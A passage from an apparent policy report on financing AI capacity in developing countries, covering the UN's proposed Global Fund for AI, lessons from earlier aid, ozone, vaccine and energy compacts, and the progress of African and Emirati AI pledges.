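In July 2025 the United Nations reviewed funding announcements for AI capacity to find such gaps. Even assuming that a planned African fund would reach all 54 African countries, it found that 48 vulnerable states in other regions "would still not necessarily be covered" by recent international, regional or philanthropic announcements. Ten of the 48 were least developed countries. The 48 make up just over half of the 92 member states in the UN's three vulnerable groups: least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island developing states.

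Guterres attributed the gap to geography, since many funds serve one nation or one part of a continent. The matching example suggests geography isn't the whole reason. Many small island states have few engineers, few customers and no large data sets that a holder would want, so a fund that reached their region might still choose other countries first.

The figure is more a warning than a count of countries left without support, because "not necessarily covered" means that some of the 48 might still get it. The UN was also counting funding announcements, and a country without a funder may still have a partner for training or testing. The categories are broad enough to include Singapore, which is formally a small island developing state but led two rounds of joint testing.

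Several vulnerable countries outside Africa have found partners since July 2025. Moldova and North Macedonia, both landlocked, were chosen for Antennas in October 2025. Cambodia and Kazakhstan have institutions in the Geneva network, and Laos and Kazakhstan joined the organisation in Shanghai. Guterres's report doesn't name the 48 countries, so it is hard to say how many of these moves reduced the total. But none of the 12 countries whose institutions the Shanghai centre listed as signing in Geneva is a small island state, and the gap has probably closed least for the smallest islands.

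A broker could best serve the countries left without a partner by publishing a list of those that have asked for something and received no offer. Neither the network nor the Shanghai organisation has promised to do this. The list might embarrass the countries that have AI capacity a little, but new donors could at least use it to see where to start.

### A Global Fund for AI

Guterres's remedy is a Global Fund for AI, which would take the choice away from individual holders. The United Nations or another suitable body would administer it. Governments and philanthropies would contribute voluntarily, and the fund would concentrate on tiers 0 and 1. A steering committee with donors, UN bodies and recipient representatives would run it, while independent technical panels assessed where the money should go. Contributions and decisions would be public, and the fund would close once it met its goals.

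He suggested an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, enough to help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Split equally among the 48 states, that is about $21 million to $63 million each. Split among all 92 vulnerable states, the lower sum is about $11 million each, roughly what Moldova's Antenna costs. A country without anything like Moldova's technical university would get less from the same money.

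Guterres also proposed less familiar sources of money, including donations from large technology platforms of between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower. He cites as a precedent a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. That took almost two decades, whereas the AI fund would need its money at the start.

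Bonds could make pledged money available sooner. Under a scheme for childhood vaccines, donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds against them, and the vaccine alliance Gavi spends the proceeds at once. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. Such a pledge is about as actionable as a promise of aid can be, because a donor that misses a payment is in default. Guterres admits that vaccine goals have a much shorter time horizon than AI capacity would. Bonds also make more sense for buildings, power supplies and university posts than for GPUs, which will be obsolete in five years, long before 20 years of pledges are paid.

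At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres chose the top of the range, which he called "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", according to a United Nations transcript. On 17 July he told the Shanghai conference that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). The fund was still a proposal on 23 November, when he attended an AI safety summit in Barbados, according to allAfrica. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue it.

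The UN has formally done what governments asked of it. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the Global Digital Compact, lists a single milestone for AI financing, the submission of Guterres's report by 25 September 2025, and marks it "Completed". Meeting that milestone did not require any government to contribute money.

### Objections to the fund

The most immediate difficulty with a pooled fund is that donors gain so little from it. A holder that gives compute directly to a receiver can ask for something back, and at least gets the credit and the friendship. If it pays into a pool, the goodwill is spread over every contributor, including those that gave least, so each donor would prefer that the others paid. Supporters can answer that this is why pooling is valuable, since money that earns no particular donor a return can go to a country that offers none. That is a good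 argument for having the fund, but it gives donors little reason to contribute.

The United States might object on other grounds. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He was speaking at a meeting on the risks of the most advanced models, and a fund that pays for training courses is not a form of governance, but the remark still makes a large American contribution through the UN look unlikely. The absence would matter beyond the lost money, because a country with a grant from the fund could, like the UAE, still need Washington's permission to buy advanced chips.

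The fund might also add to the confusion. The UN's own financing report warns of duplicate administration and competition between funds. A pooled Digital Cooperation Fund already exists, and its annual report, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), lists five participating UN bodies. The Joint Sustainable Development Goals Fund also has a window for digital projects. Guterres's advisers concluded in 2024 that existing UN funds struggle to raise private money, have little AI expertise and don't always pay anyone outside the UN system. Fixing these defects might be quicker than negotiating a new institution, but a fund that mostly pays UN agencies would need substantial changes before it could run a national computing centre.

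In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) raised a more basic objection to the UN's whole approach to AI, rather than to the fund specifically. McNeil argued that spreading AI quickly depends on investment and expertise from large technology companies in rich countries, so the UN risks reinforcing the concentration of power that its own scientific panel describes. This criticism applies most to the matching mechanism, because the companies' reward is access to new markets. It applies less to the fund, because a country can use untied money to hire engineers, collect its own data or adapt an open model, and because Guterres wants to keep commercial interests from having too much influence over decisions. But if recipients spent their grants on cloud credits, most of the money would go to a few companies that already own most of the world's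 compute, and some of those companies might also be donors.

What the fund should buy is an open question. Compute, models and training numbers "tell only part of the story", according to UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of a paper that the UN's scientific panel published in November 2026. Expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the ability to test AI systems also matter, and countries can build AI capacity in more than one way. This broader view is sensible, but it makes the fund harder to cost. Because Guterres's minimum capacity has no stated size, nobody can yet work out whether $1 billion would bring 10 countries up to it or 50. A pilot in three very different tier 0 countries, with published costs, would be a cheap way to find out.

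The proposed method of payment could also disadvantage the countries the fund is meant to help. Guterres suggests releasing money as recipients reach agreed results, as the Global Fund does for health. Countries with reliable power and experienced officials will reach them sooner, while a tier 0 country may miss a target because of blackouts that its grant was too small to prevent. He partly addresses this by recommending ordinary grants, based on a proposal, where other money is scarce. Countries would still need someone to write the proposal, so the fund would do well to pay for that first.

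Another idea, from the Barbados summit, needs less money and fewer willing holders. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had made a similar proposal for regional hubs, shared compute and a voluntary trust fund or system of credits. The summit's formal text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua reported no amounts or dates.

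If ten small states that each needed 200,000 GPU hours a year pooled their demand, they could keep about 230 GPUs busy around the clock, enough to justify a proper machine with its own technicians. They would also need only one partner instead of ten. In the worked example, D could share holder 3's place if C agreed to apply jointly. C would get the place anyway, so it has no reason to give up half unless D contributes something. A modest fund that paid D's share of a larger place would give C that reason, and the holder would have only one agreement to sign.

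## How older compacts fared in aid, climate and health

Some government agreements to share money, technology and medicines are old enough to have measurable results. Five of them tried different ways to get promises kept: published targets, conditions on the receiver, payment for verified cuts, standing contracts with companies, and small groups of donors that each backed one country.

### Precise targets and peer pressure

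In the 2005 *Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness*, donor and recipient governments agreed to coordinate aid better, make it more predictable and align it with recipients' own plans. They committed to measure progress against 12 indicators and to set targets for 2010 that would require action from both sides. They attached no penalty to missing a target and relied instead on "continued high-level political support, peer pressure and coordinated actions".

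By 2010 they had narrowly met only one of the 13 targets, according to *Are We Ready to Meet Today's Development Challenges?* by Koenders and Abdel-Malek (2011), who co-chaired the working party responsible for the effort. That target concerned coordinated technical support, which the Center for Global Development, a think tank, described as a commitment by donors "to talk more to each other". Talking more requires little of donors, so the result fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument that states mostly keep the promises that require least of them.

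The OECD's *Aid Effectiveness 2011* (2011) found that recipient governments appeared to have gone further than donors in carrying out their commitments. This is some evidence against Chayes and Chayes's view that states mostly fail to comply because of ambiguous wording or limited means, since the targets were exact and the richer side fell further short. The comparison is rough, though, because donors and recipients had different things to do.

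Donors' results also varied a good deal. Social Watch's *Aid effectiveness targets have been missed* reports that Denmark met seven of its targets, Ireland six, Australia and Sweden five each, the United Kingdom three, France two and the United States one. Since all faced the same peer pressure, the differences probably came from domestic politics and habits. A recipient that had reformed its budget system could hardly punish a slow donor by undoing the reform.

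The targets did make the failure visible. If governments had promised only "better" aid, they could have pointed to real improvements in some areas and declared success. In the terms used for AI pledges, the Paris commitments were actionable, but governments mostly didn't deliver on them.

### Conditions first, then a five-year limit

The United States set stricter conditions for recipients. In 2004 Congress created the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an aid agency that offers large grants, called compacts, to poor countries that are comparatively well governed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Millennium Challenge Corporation* (2026), a country must pass at least 11 of 22 indicators compiled by outside organisations. It must also reach a minimum score for personal freedom, and either beat the median of its income group on controlling corruption or reach a minimum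 score for government accountability.

After the board selects a country, the country studies what most holds back its growth, proposes projects to deal with it and carries them out under MCC's supervision. The grant is usually between $100 million and $700 million. MCC commits the whole sum when the board approves the compact, so the country does not have to wait for a new vote in Congress every year. The country has five years from the launch to finish the projects.

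MCC has signed 50 compacts in 33 countries, worth over $18 billion. By September 2025 it had completed 34 of them at a cost of $11.4 billion, or about $334 million each, according to MCC's *Programmatic Updates*. The 34 include compacts in Madagascar and Mali that MCC ended early after coups. Even so, MCC has a strong record of delivering the money it promises. Recipient countries often contribute money too. Mongolia committed $112 million alongside an American grant of $350 million. Benin is contributing $204 million to a road project and the United States $202 million, the first time a partner has contributed more than the United States.

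The time limit stops projects from dragging on, but it has moved much of the delay to the start. A country has to be ready to build before its five years begin, and the average wait between selection and launch has grown from three years to five. Problems also arise after launch. Lesotho's $300 million compact started in March 2024, and by the time the main irrigation contract was ready to sign, the remaining time and money no longer looked sufficient for the planned 4,000 acres. In Malawi, costs had risen well above planners' estimates from the pandemic. By the end of September 2025, MCC had spent about $19 million on Lesotho's compact and $15.5 million on Malawi's $350 million compact.

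MCC's board had voted to end both that August. They were among seven compacts and five smaller programmes that it terminated or stopped developing after the Trump administration's review of foreign aid. Saldinger (2025) reported in *Scoop* that the final cuts were narrower than an earlier proposal to end more than half of MCC's programmes. The Center for Global Development's *What Are They Thinking* warned that cuts on that scale would affect whether poor countries saw the United States as a reliable partner.

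Cost overruns can explain Lesotho and Malawi, but perhaps not every case on the list. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2025 MCC began judging programmes partly by "America First" criteria, which its founding law doesn't authorise, and that it has published no method for applying them. Contrary to past practice, MCC also didn't post its notices to Congress about the compacts it ended. Congress took back $1.2 billion, about a third of what it had appropriated for MCC from 2023 to 2026. Only one of the board's four private seats is filled, and that member is due to step down in December 2026. Unless Congress or the president acts, the board will then be unable to make any decisions.

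MCC's rules let the holder stop, but give the receiver nothing if the holder stops for reasons of its own. As in the repeated-exchange example, a holder with little to gain from another round is more likely to leave. A donor does need some way out, though. When soldiers overthrew Niger's government, MCC ended Niger's half of a regional compact for a road from the coast of Benin to Niger's capital. Benin had a separate agreement, so its half could continue, with the route changed to cover 77 kilometres inside Benin.

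### Paying for verified cuts

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries got later deadlines, and in 1991 the parties set up a Multilateral Fund to help them pay for the change. The treaty recognises that these countries' capacity to meet their obligations depends on receiving money and technology, so the two sides' promises depend on each other in law. A committee with equal numbers from developing and richer countries approves the spending.

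A country typically signs an agreement with the Fund that covers several years and limits its use of a chemical for each year. The Fund pays in tranches and releases each one only after the country has met the conditions for it, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. If a country agreed to cut its use of a refrigerant from 100 tonnes to 65 but was still using 80 when the next tranche came due, the Fund would hold back the payment. The Fund also supports a national ozone unit in each country, so some officials are responsible for meeting the limits and reporting the figures.

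From 1991 to 2025, governments pledged $5.14 billion to the Fund, which approved $4.49 billion in projects and disbursed $3.90 billion, or 76% of the pledges, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Part of the gap is due to unfinished work, as the Fund has completed 86% of the 10,584 projects it has supported in 144 countries. Developing countries have phased out just over 510,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by how much harm each does, including all their chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once the standard coolant in refrigerators. The availability of substitutes and the Protocol's restrictions on trade with countries outside it also contributed.

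Every three years an expert panel estimates what developing countries will need, and governments then negotiate the budget. The budget rose from $160 million for 1991–93 to $965 million for 2024–26, according to the Multilateral Fund. For 2027–29 the Ozone Secretariat reported an estimated need of $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion. In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, according to the Secretariat, but only $360 million of that is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years. The total is 41% to 58% of the estimated need. An independent estimate makes such a shortfall visible but doesn't oblige anyone to fill it.

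Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report their own production and use of the chemicals it controls, and scientists can check those reports against measurements of the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 were rising years after production should have ended, and the parties formally asked for an investigation. According to the Ozone Secretariat, measurements then helped show which regions the gas was coming from. There is now a similar mismatch between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas. In November 2026 the parties encouraged countries to share data voluntarily and asked for more analysis, but they couldn't agree on terms for new monitoring stations in the Global South, where coverage is thin.

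### Virus samples for vaccines

In 2007 Indonesia refused to share samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus unless it got a legally binding agreement on what it would receive in return, according to *Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders*. Vaccine makers needed the samples and couldn't easily get them elsewhere, so Indonesia, a middle-income country, had a good deal of leverage over much richer ones.

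Four years later the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. The framework is not binding, but it produces binding contracts. *A roadmap to equity in pandemic preparedness, prevention and response* notes that others have praised this feature as innovative. Countries send flu viruses with pandemic potential to a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates, and a manufacturer that wants a sample has to sign a contract with WHO. Vaccine makers typically either commit at least 10% of their output to WHO as it leaves the factory during a pandemic, or reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices, according to *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty*. Companies that use the network also pay a yearly contribution, which finances preparation in poorer countries.

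By 2026 WHO had signed more than 100 of these contracts and secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. It had also collected $350 million from companies and supported 86 countries. The 11% is valuable but far less than the world would need. *Global production capacity of seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccines in 2023* puts world capacity at 4.13 billion pandemic doses in a moderate case and 8.26 billion in the best case. WHO's share would be about 450 million or 910 million doses, enough for one dose for roughly one person in 18 or one in nine.

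Contracts did at least replace donation pledges that had failed. After earlier outbreaks, manufacturers had pledged 110 million doses to a WHO stockpile of bird flu vaccine. According to the National Academies' *Appendix A*, these pledges came to nothing once the 2009 pandemic, caused by a different strain, showed that stored vaccine would probably be a poor match for the next virus. A share of whatever vaccine factories are making when a pandemic starts can't become outdated in the same way.

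Nobody knows whether the contracts will hold, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011. Governments could block exports from factories on their territory, regardless of what the company had signed. The framework didn't cover COVID-19, but in the first year of vaccination against it, more than 80% of Pfizer-BioNTech doses went through direct deals with rich countries rather than the pooled scheme that was supposed to share them.

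The framework also has a gap that matters for AI. *Navigating the policy landscape* notes that a virus's genetic sequence does not count as biological material under the framework, so it can be shared without the contract that comes with a physical sample. A company that can make a vaccine from the sequence alone has less reason to sign one. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* says that WHO has bargained less effectively for poor countries than its members expected. By contrast, the manufacturers' trade association, the IFPMA, complained that one company lost 40% of its vaccine production capacity in 2021 because it lacked legal clarity about using the best strain from a certain country. A receiving country that restricts access to its resource too tightly can therefore reduce the benefits available to share.

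### Donor groups for coal-dependent countries

Each Just Energy Transition Partnership links a small group of rich donors to one country that wants to burn less coal or build more renewable power. France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union offered South Africa $8.5 billion in November 2021. Similar groups promised $20 billion to Indonesia and $15.5 billion to Vietnam in late 2022, and €2.5 billion to Senegal in 2023.

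This arrangement is the closest of the five in form to the small groups now forming around AI, and its headline figures need the most explanation. According to South Africa's investment plan of November 2022, only about 4% of the $8.5 billion offered was grants. The rest was loans, some on commercial terms, and guarantees. The plan put the cost of the transition at about $98 billion over five years, more than 11 times the offer. In Indonesia and Vietnam, half the total was private investment that donors hoped to attract but no government could promise.

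The money came slowly. A year after the announcement, South Africa had signed loans of €300 million each with France and Germany, about 7% of the pledge. A single percentage can mislead, because a guarantee may be effective without ever paying out, and a bank may approve a loan years before the project is ready to use the money. But the receiving country has to repay a loan, unlike a gift.

In March 2025 the United States withdrew from the South African, Indonesian and Vietnamese partnerships. South Africa lost $56 million in grants and up to $1 billion in possible investment. Because other donors had joined or raised their offers, the total fell only from $13.8 billion to $12.8 billion. In Indonesia, Germany replaced the United States as co-leader alongside Japan. A partnership with the United States alone would have ended, so having several donors gives some protection. None of the agreements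 required the United States to pay anything for leaving.

### The seven questions across five cases

| Question | Paris Declaration | MCC compact | Multilateral Fund | Influenza framework | Energy partnerships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | Donors and recipients together | The United States and one country | Richer parties together; each developing country separately | WHO and each manufacturer | Several donors and one country |
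| How much? | 13 measurable targets | A fixed grant | Yearly limits on chemicals; an agreed sum for each country | Usually 10% or more of pandemic vaccine output | A headline sum, mostly loans |
| By when? | 2010 | Five years from launch | Yearly limits; three-year budgets | When a pandemic starts | Three to five years |
| Paid from what? | Ordinary aid budgets | Money Congress has appropriated | Contributions negotiated every three years | Companies' output and yearly fees | Loans, guarantees and a few grants, with private money hoped for in some |
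| In return for what? | Reforms by recipients | Good scores, and often co-financing | Ending use of the chemicals | Virus samples | Less coal or more renewable power |
| Checked by whom? | An OECD survey | Outside indicators and published evaluations | The Fund's reviews and measurements of the air | WHO | Mostly the partners themselves |
| What follows a failure? | Embarrassment | The receiver can lose the grant | The next tranche waits | A claim for breach of contract, so far untested | Nothing stated |

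Setting a clear quantity and date was not enough in Paris. The Multilateral Fund combined set quantities with instalments and an outside check, and it achieved by far the most. Only the influenza contracts could put a supplier in legal breach for withholding support. In the other four compacts, a donor that stops paying risks little beyond its reputation.

Five cases can't show which feature made the difference, because they also differ in subject, size and the interests behind them. Replacing a refrigerant was probably easier than reforming how dozens of aid agencies work.

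### What Oxford learned from nine global funds

A wider comparison had broadly similar findings. In *Financing the AI Triad*, a white paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026) examined nine funds to inform how data, algorithms and compute could be financed in poorer countries. They chose funds in very different fields and looked for features that the more effective ones shared. The nine include Gavi, the health-focused Global Fund and the Green Climate Fund, but none of the five arrangements in the table.

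Effective funds share five features. They spread authority among donors, recipients and independent experts, let countries set priorities, and offer money that recipients can plan around. They also tie payment to results, revising the measures as evidence comes in, and guard against fraud. Velasco and colleagues turn these features into specific rules for an AI fund. No contributor would hold more than 20% of the votes. Donors would top up the fund every three to five years, and it would keep a reserve equal to 12 months of spending. Countries would get a first instalment for one year, and the next would depend on a review.

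They also identify two ways funds go wrong. Companies with something to sell may gain too much influence, as when drug makers on Gavi's board helped keep prices opaque. Or a fund may depend on too few donors, whose preferences then override local ones. They cite the Global Fund, which raised 92% of its resources in one funding round from 50 donors, and whose donor-chosen indicators displaced Liberia's own health targets. If 50 donors are too few, a pairing with one holder is much worse off. The 20% limit on votes can't apply to it, and the nearest substitute would be an outside reviewer whom neither government can dismiss.

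Velasco and colleagues call their framework preliminary because it rests on analogy, and they write that direct application to AI financing "remains untested." They also say that no published research systematically examines which ways of financing AI capacity succeed or fail in low-income countries.

The sample is also limited to nine established funds, so the comparison can't show whether funds that collapsed had the same features. Some of the results have other causes too. AIDS-related deaths in countries that the Global Fund supports fell by 73% between 2002 and 2023, but over the same years treatment became much cheaper and governments spent more of their own money on it. The five features look sensible, and most would be easy for a new programme to adopt, but the evidence that they cause success is weak.

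### How far the analogy with AI goes

The ozone donors were protecting themselves as well as helping others, since people in Norway benefit when a factory in Ghana stops releasing CFCs. Similarly, a flu sample from Indonesia may save lives in the United States. Compute and training mostly benefit the recipient. If a Kenyan university learns to build speech models, most of the benefit goes to Kenya, while the country that supplied the computer gets goodwill and perhaps some business. Evaluation support is closer to the ozone case, because a weakness that Kenyan testers find in a widely used model affects its users everywhere. An agreement to let Washington check where its chips are is also closer to the ozone case. If countries with AI capacity act mainly in their own interest, pledges of these two kinds should be easier to sustain than gifts of GPU hours.

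Private ownership is not necessarily an obstacle. Private companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, but a developing country could order the factories on its own soil to stop and use the Fund's money to help them convert. Tier 0 countries have no such authority over the American companies that own most of the world's compute. Governments that do have that authority can more easily forbid a company to export chips than make it give them away.

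The influenza framework offers a way around this, because WHO signs contracts directly with companies, which agree because they need the virus samples. A similar contract for AI might let a company test its products in a country's health system in return for a share of its computing time. But the company could probably go to a neighbouring country, whereas a vaccine maker facing a new flu strain has fewer sources of samples. Several countries would have to offer access jointly to have anything like Indonesia's leverage in 2007. They would also face the same problem as with genetic sequences, because data sets, like test sets, are easy to copy.

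Velasco and colleagues would limit any one supplier to 25% of a fund's compute. That suits a large fund, which could buy from four or more companies. A country that wants 64 GPUs in one room can't sensibly split the order four ways, so a small pairing needs some other protection against dependence on one supplier, such as software that runs on more than one company's machines.

A bigger difference is that computing hardware ages quickly. Once a factory has switched to a new refrigerant, it normally stays switched, and the Fund can move on. A computing centre needs new chips every few years, so a single payment buys only a few years of compute. Long preparation makes this worse. Suppose the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, and a country spends five years preparing, as MCC's partners now do on average. If the agreement names a chip model at the start, the machines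 that arrive will do a quarter of the work that the same money could buy by then.

The failed vaccine stockpile had the same defect, and the later contracts suggest the remedy. A holder could promise a fixed share of the hours, say half a per cent, on whatever supercomputer it is running that year. The share would grow more valuable as the holder upgraded. But if the holder cut its own computing budget, the receiver would get less too, so the agreement should add a minimum number of hours. Velasco and colleagues similarly warn against rigid long-term commitments that tie countries to obsolete technology.

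A five-year compact suits the parts of AI capacity that last longer than a GPU, such as the power grid. MCC's compact in Nepal is paying for 297 kilometres of transmission lines, and Senegal's is extending the grid around Dakar and in rural areas. Such grants may help a future computing centre more than chips would, although nobody announced them as AI support.

Verification is the hardest part to transfer to AI. Ozone negotiators could add up very different chemicals by weighting each one by its known effect on the ozone layer. AI capacity has no common unit. Nobody can say how many GPU hours equal one trained engineer, or whether a country with more of both has become better at using AI. A fund that paid only for GPU hours might get them on machines that hardly anyone used for anything worthwhile. It would make more sense to measure and pay for each kind of support separately, using measures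 such as GPU hours used, engineers who pass a test, and systems that a ministry has tested before buying.

Scientists could detect CFC-11 in the atmosphere without permission from the country that released it, but nothing in AI allows a similar check. The country supplying AI capacity has the usage logs, while the receiving country knows which jobs its engineers submitted, when they ran and whether the results came back. If both keep logs and give them to an outside auditor, the auditor can compare them and catch a supplier that reports hours it never provided. The comparison would not catch two governments that both want to overstate the total.

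## What became of the AI pledges

Governments can usually exaggerate their support without falsifying records, by describing an announcement as a payment or a payment as already received. Sorting pledges into five stages, each with its own standard of evidence, makes this harder.

| Stage | What has happened | Evidence that is enough | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | A government or company has publicly promised to provide something | Its own statement | A proposal from somebody who wouldn't be paying |
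| Signed | The parties that have to act have put their names to what each will do | The text, or matching accounts from both sides | A declaration in which no signatory undertakes to pay or supply |
| Funded | The payer has set aside money or machine time for the purpose | A budget line, a signed loan, an allocation of hours | A total in a speech |
| Delivered | Support has reached its users | Usage logs, a working machine, trainees who passed a test | The number of hours or places on offer |
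| Withdrawn | One side has ended its promise | A public statement or a cancelled contract | Silence |

The stage listed for each pledge is a minimum, since the pledge may have gone further than anyone has reported. Parts of one pledge can also be at different stages. If a donor has lent $100 million of a promised $1 billion, the other $900 million has still only been announced.

A pledge can skip stages or end at any stage. Formal withdrawals are rare because a government that loses interest gains nothing by announcing it. For example, the 2-gigawatt data centre in the 2024 memorandum between India and the UAE is missing from later lists of what the two countries had agreed.

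### The $60 billion Africa AI Fund

On 4 April 2025, African ministers and officials signed a declaration on AI in Kigali, Rwanda. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the text and lists 52 countries as signatories, along with the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance of governments that promotes digital development. Most of the commitments begin with "We shall", including those to deploy computing infrastructure in every region of the continent and to adopt an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. The sentence about money is in the passive voice: "A $60 billion Africa AI Fund will be established". It mentions public, private and philanthropic capital but no contributor, date or founder, so the fund is only announced, despite the 52 countries' signatures.

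The sum is 20 times the upper end of what Guterres suggested for a Global Fund for AI, and almost 12 times what governments pledged to the ozone fund in 34 years. Few of the signatories could pay much of it. News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) cites African Development Bank figures showing that public debt averaged 66% of GDP in 2024, with more than 20 countries in debt distress or at high risk of it. Most of the money would have to come from outside, and the most likely donors were largely missing from Kigali. Okolo (2025), in *AI is not Africa's savior*, noted that prominent funders of African AI, especially European and North American development agencies, were absent, and linked this to Rwanda's conflict with the Democratic Republic of Congo.

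A month after the summit, a Moroccan representative was reassured that someone had at least estimated the fund's cost. A Senegalese official expected nothing concrete before the next African Union summit. That summit had passed by January 2026, when News Ghana described the fund as "largely on paper", with no funding formula, no timetable and no division of contributions between governments, development banks and investors.

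The Africa AI Council, which was meant to oversee the fund, has made more progress. Smart Africa's board set it up in November 2025 with seven ministers and eight independent members, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). The council's job is to make recommendations, and the announcement doesn't mention the fund. The council first met in person in March 2026, at a mobile industry fair in Barcelona, and discussed policy, capacity building and partnerships, Tech Africa News (2026) reported. Its independent members include managers from Google, Microsoft and the mobile operator Orange. If the council did gain control of the $60 billion, it would face the same conflict of interest that drug makers posed on Gavi's board, because some council members work for companies that might sell to the fund.

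Other plans have since appeared alongside the Kigali fund. In October 2026 the African Development Bank and UNDP were moving the AI 10 Billion Initiative from launch into delivery (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery*). In November Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the bank, proposed a $10 billion Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). He would probably not have proposed another fund if the Kigali one had been attracting money.

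One contributor naming an amount would bring the Africa AI Fund closer to the funded stage than another summit would. Private investment funds often start work after a "first close", when they have raised part of their target. A first close of $500 million would be less than 1% of the $60 billion target, but it would show that some contributors were willing to pay.

### The UAE's $1 billion for Africa

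The UAE announced its AI for Development Initiative at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. It planned to invest $1 billion in African projects in fields such as education, farming, health care and digital identity, according to Semafor's *UAE pledges $1B in AI investment into Africa* (2025). The Abu Dhabi Exports Office (ADEX), which finances Emirati exports, runs the initiative.

The UAE's AI for Development initiative relies mainly on buyer's credit, according to Gulf News' *Demand tops $1bn for UAE’s AI for Development initiative in Africa*. Once an African customer has agreed to buy from an Emirati company, the customer's government joins the deal and borrows the money from the Abu Dhabi Exports Office (ADEX). An African start-up that sells AI tools could therefore end up competing with Emirati companies whose sales ADEX finances, although Munga (2026), in *A Kenya Technology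 Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, describes the initiative as a fund for African start-ups.

A loan includes a gift if its interest rate is lower than the borrower would otherwise pay. Suppose ADEX lends a government $50 million at 3% a year, repaid in ten equal yearly instalments of $5.86 million. If the government would otherwise have borrowed at 5%, those instalments are worth $45.3 million today, so the loan gives it a benefit of about $4.7 million, or 9% of the amount lent. If ADEX also charged 5%, the benefit would be zero. The size of any gift therefore depends on ADEX's actual rates, which none of the accounts of the initiative gives. Loans are also a poor fit for many of the countries with the least AI capacity, because they can't safely borrow more.

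At a forum in Abu Dhabi on 18 November 2026, Stefaniya Ilina of ADEX gave the first figures on the initiative's progress. Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026) quotes her as saying that "almost more than 10 per cent" of the money "is being currently deployed", and reports inquiries worth over $1 billion. That would be about $100 million deployed. As with Italy's GPU hours, "deployed" is ambiguous, and could mean that ADEX has approved a loan, signed it or paid it out. The inquiries are also a poor measure of African demand, since Gulf News attributes them to Emirati exporters looking for finance.

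The press accounts of the forum don't name any project that the $1 billion has paid for. The National's *Adex and UAE are turning AI ambition into action across borders* (2026), which the newspaper produced in partnership with ADEX, reports on G42's work in Angola, Togo, Ivory Coast and Uganda. The Angolan project dates from 2021, four years before the initiative existed, and the article doesn't say that the initiative financed the other three.

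The National's *Adex leads joint UAE-Africa initiative leveraging AI to advance development* (2025), an earlier article that was also a paid partnership, made a more specific promise. It said that design of the first "Smart Resilient Future Zones", areas for AI projects in education and farming, would begin in 2026. The accounts of the forum don't mention these zones. The zones may still be in design, as planned, but a progress report would normally include them.

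The Abu Dhabi Fund for Development, ADEX's parent, now has capacity on a group of Emirati satellites that can monitor projects by comparing images of a building site over time and flagging changes. It has announced no plans to use them in Africa. Satellite images could show construction progress at a data centre in Togo, but confirming that anyone was using its computers would require usage logs.

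ADEX says the initiative is partly funded, and no published evidence shows that it has delivered anything. A list of loans by country, amount and exporter would settle both points. Lenders often keep contract prices confidential for good commercial reasons, but ADEX could publish the borrowers and totals without revealing what each server cost.

### The Kenyan data centre

In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion data centre for Kenya. It would run on geothermal power from a site about 100 kilometres from Nairobi, and the companies would use it to sell Microsoft's cloud services to governments and businesses. Kenya was to provide land, terms for buying power and help with regulation. The match looked fairly good because the companies had chips and capital, and Kenya had clean electricity available day and night.

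The centre was due to open in May 2026. That month, Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to go ahead. Ruto blamed a shortage of electricity, saying the project would have taken a third of Kenya's installed capacity of about 3,000 megawatts and that "we would need to shut off power for half the country" to switch it on.

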